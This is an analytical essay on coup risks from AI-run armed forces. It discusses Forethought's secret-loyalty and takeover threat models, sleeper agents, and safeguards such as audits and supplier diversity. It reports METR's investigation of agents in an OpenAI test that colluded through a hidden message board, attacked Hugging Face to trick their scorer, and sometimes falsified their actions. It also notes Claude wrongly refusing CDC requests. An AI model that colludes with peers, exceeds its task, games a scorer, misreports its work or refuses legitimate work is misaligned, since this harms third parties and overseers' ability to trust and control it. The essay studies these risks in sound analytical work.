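An AI system has a secret loyalty if it covertly obeys someone other than its apparent master. Forethought's report describes how the head of an AI company might create one. He would replace most of his staff with AI systems that obeyed him, then order them to build a new model that was secretly loyal to him. That model would help to build its successors and pass the loyalty on to them, until one of them controlled military robots. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Every copy of a compromised model would carry the same loyalty,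 so the head of the company would not have to win over soldiers one at a time, as a plotter among the mamluks in Cairo did. But until AI can do the engineers' work, he would have to tell some engineers about the plan, and any of them could expose him.

An intruder might disable some of the army's machines and take command of others without the builder's help, and a small force could be enough if nobody else intervened. Japan had to persuade Indian prisoners to change sides when it recruited them in 1942, whereas an intruder would only have to defeat the machines' security. A ruler could make this harder by keeping his machines off shared networks, but they would then be harder to command and update.

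Technicians and officers might use their existing access to take over. Forethought's report warns that senior officials could demand sole use of the most capable systems on security grounds, then use them to gain more power. The commanders at Samarra were in a similar position, but they depended on their men. Unpaid soldiers killed one of them, Wasif, in 867, and two years later the rank and file turned against their officers. A technician in control of machines would not need to keep soldiers loyal, but he would have to worry about colleagues with the same access.

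The ruler himself could help AI systems with aims of their own to take power. Forethought's report points out that plotters might stage a coup using such systems while being deceived by them, and later lose power to them. Machiavelli describes a Byzantine emperor who made a similar mistake. He brought in Turkish troops, and they then refused to leave.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for six days.

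OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could exploit flaws in software, and meant to keep them apart. Some of the tasks were mistakenly made impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat noticed traces of one another in a shared software store, and one of them set up a message board there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and gained access to its servers.

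METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's private data.

The agents were surprisingly well organised. One of them sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but gave the others useful information. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90 per cent soon joined it. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it might help the group to cheat and because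 they tended to help their peers. At least one agent refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes its reasoning that the activity was malicious.

A ruler might divide his machines into separate groups that check one another, much as Charles Wood wanted Indian regiments so different that one would fire on another. The agents in OpenAI's test were also supposed to be separate, but within three days of setting up the message board, hundreds of them were pursuing a common plan. Several models took part in the test, though one internal model was responsible for most of the attack. Separating copies of the same model may therefore protect a ruler less than he expects.

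The incident is much weaker evidence about armed machines. OpenAI had asked these agents to break into software, so attacking a server was close to their assigned work. Their goal was a passing score, and METR reports no attempt to gain lasting power. They controlled no weapons, and the attack faded after many of their runs ended on 12 July. Today's armed robots still depend on their crews. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That is a fair description for software that might one day direct armed machines, but the attack does not show that the robots now in Ukraine could mutiny.

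### The supplier as a mercenary captain

A ruler who buys AI from a company might come to depend on that company, as Italian cities depended on hired captains. The best-documented dispute between an AI developer and a defence ministry involves the American company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

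American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Department of War prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI made possible.

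On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept, and said he would otherwise declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from defence work, or perhaps use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

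Two courts have since ruled differently under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the Washington case defines a supply chain risk more broadly and, in the court's view, does not require hostile intent.

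The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Anthropic had much less power over Claude after delivery than a mercenary captain had over his men. The Swiss cantons could recall their regiments from France, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no access to its model once the government had deployed it. The company could not directly see how the government used Claude or use technical means to enforce its restrictions on that use.

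The company's influence came mainly from training the model. According to Mondaq, the appeals court concluded that this training could constrain military operations even if the company had no later access. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), adds that the court considered updates the company could in theory supply. A developer in this position is more like the men who trained mamluks in the citadel than like a captain who leads troops in the field.

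Hegseth had threatened either to ban Anthropic as a danger or to compel its services as essential, and his department kept negotiating with the company after the ban. The California court took this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. Venice was in a similar position with Carmagnola, whom it could neither trust nor let go. But Venice feared he would fight for its enemies, while Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. A government with several good suppliers has less to fear from any one of them, and each supplier has less power to insist on limits.

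### Safeguards and their difficulties

One proposed safeguard is to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. Forethought's report recommends that developers write this rule into the documents that describe how their models should behave, and into their contracts with governments. The systems should also refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into another model.

Such a rule protects people only as far as the law does. Nobody prosecuted Dyer for the massacre at Amritsar, so a machine that refused only plainly illegal orders might have fired too. A ruler who controlled the legislature and the courts could also make his orders legal. Even under a good law, the machine would have to judge what was happening, and its commander could tell it that an unarmed crowd was an armed band.

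Mistaken refusals are also a problem. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The appeals court in Washington accepted the Department of War's concern that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). An army worried about this risk will want systems that refuse as little as possible.

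Divided control is meant to stop any one person from commanding enough machines for a coup. Forethought's report also advises armies to buy AI from several suppliers, which could reduce the danger from hidden loyalties. Suppose an army has five automated forces, a coup needs any three of them, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being secretly loyal to a plotter. If these chances are independent, the plotter has about a 0.9 per cent chance of controlling at least three forces. If all five run the same software, one hidden loyalty gives him every force, so his chance is 10 per cent.

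Using several suppliers also gives intruders more ways in. In the same example, the chance that at least one force is compromised rises from 10 per cent to 41 per cent. An army may accept this higher risk if one disloyal force could do only limited harm. The people in charge of the forces could also conspire, as the leaders of three corps did at Samarra when they agreed on a caliph who would not punish them.

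Independent auditors could look for secret loyalties by examining a model, its training data and its training code, but a well-hidden loyalty might never appear in a test. Auditors might also have no suspicious act to start from. METR's investigation was difficult even though an incident had already come to light. The investigators received about 1,300 long records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and had to analyse them with AI tools that were often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had falsified some of their own actions, although the examples that METR found were small tests.

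Auditors also depend on the company they are auditing. OpenAI agreed the scope of the investigation with METR and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where the report notes this. METR also acknowledges that it needs good relations with AI companies and that it considered the risk of discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A government in a hurry to deploy new weapons might not wait that long.

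A ruler has good reason to want some of these safeguards, such as audits, because machines secretly loyal to someone else would threaten him too. He has much less reason to want machines that can refuse his own orders. Forethought's report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections, but argues that he could not remove all of them alone. Its example is technically enforced terms of service. Anthropic's restrictions were only contractual, so they don't test this idea, but they do show how much pressure a government can put on a supplier that insists on limits.

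### Who decides what a machine refuses

At Peshawar in 1930, the Garhwali soldiers decided for themselves, overnight, not to go back into the city. The maker of an automated force would decide in advance which orders the machines should refuse, perhaps years before anyone gave those orders.

The machines might also respond more uniformly than soldiers. At Peshawar two platoons refused duty, but other troops had already fired. If every machine ran the same software, all of them might refuse to carry out a massacre, or none might, depending on the software's rules. The July attack suggests that copies do not always behave identically, since at least one agent declined to take part, though this did not stop the other 700.

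Ordinary soldiers could refuse orders, but with machines that power passes to whoever decides what they will refuse. If a company decides, the governed depend on executives they did not choose and cannot remove. Hegseth's objection to a supplier's veto has some force, because an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights. But a ruler who meant to stay in office illegally could use the same argument to remove the limits that might stop him. A legislature could instead set those limits in public, and courts could check that the machines followed them. This would protect people only where the legislature and courts were independent of the ruler, as they seldom were where rulers relied on outsiders to control their subjects.
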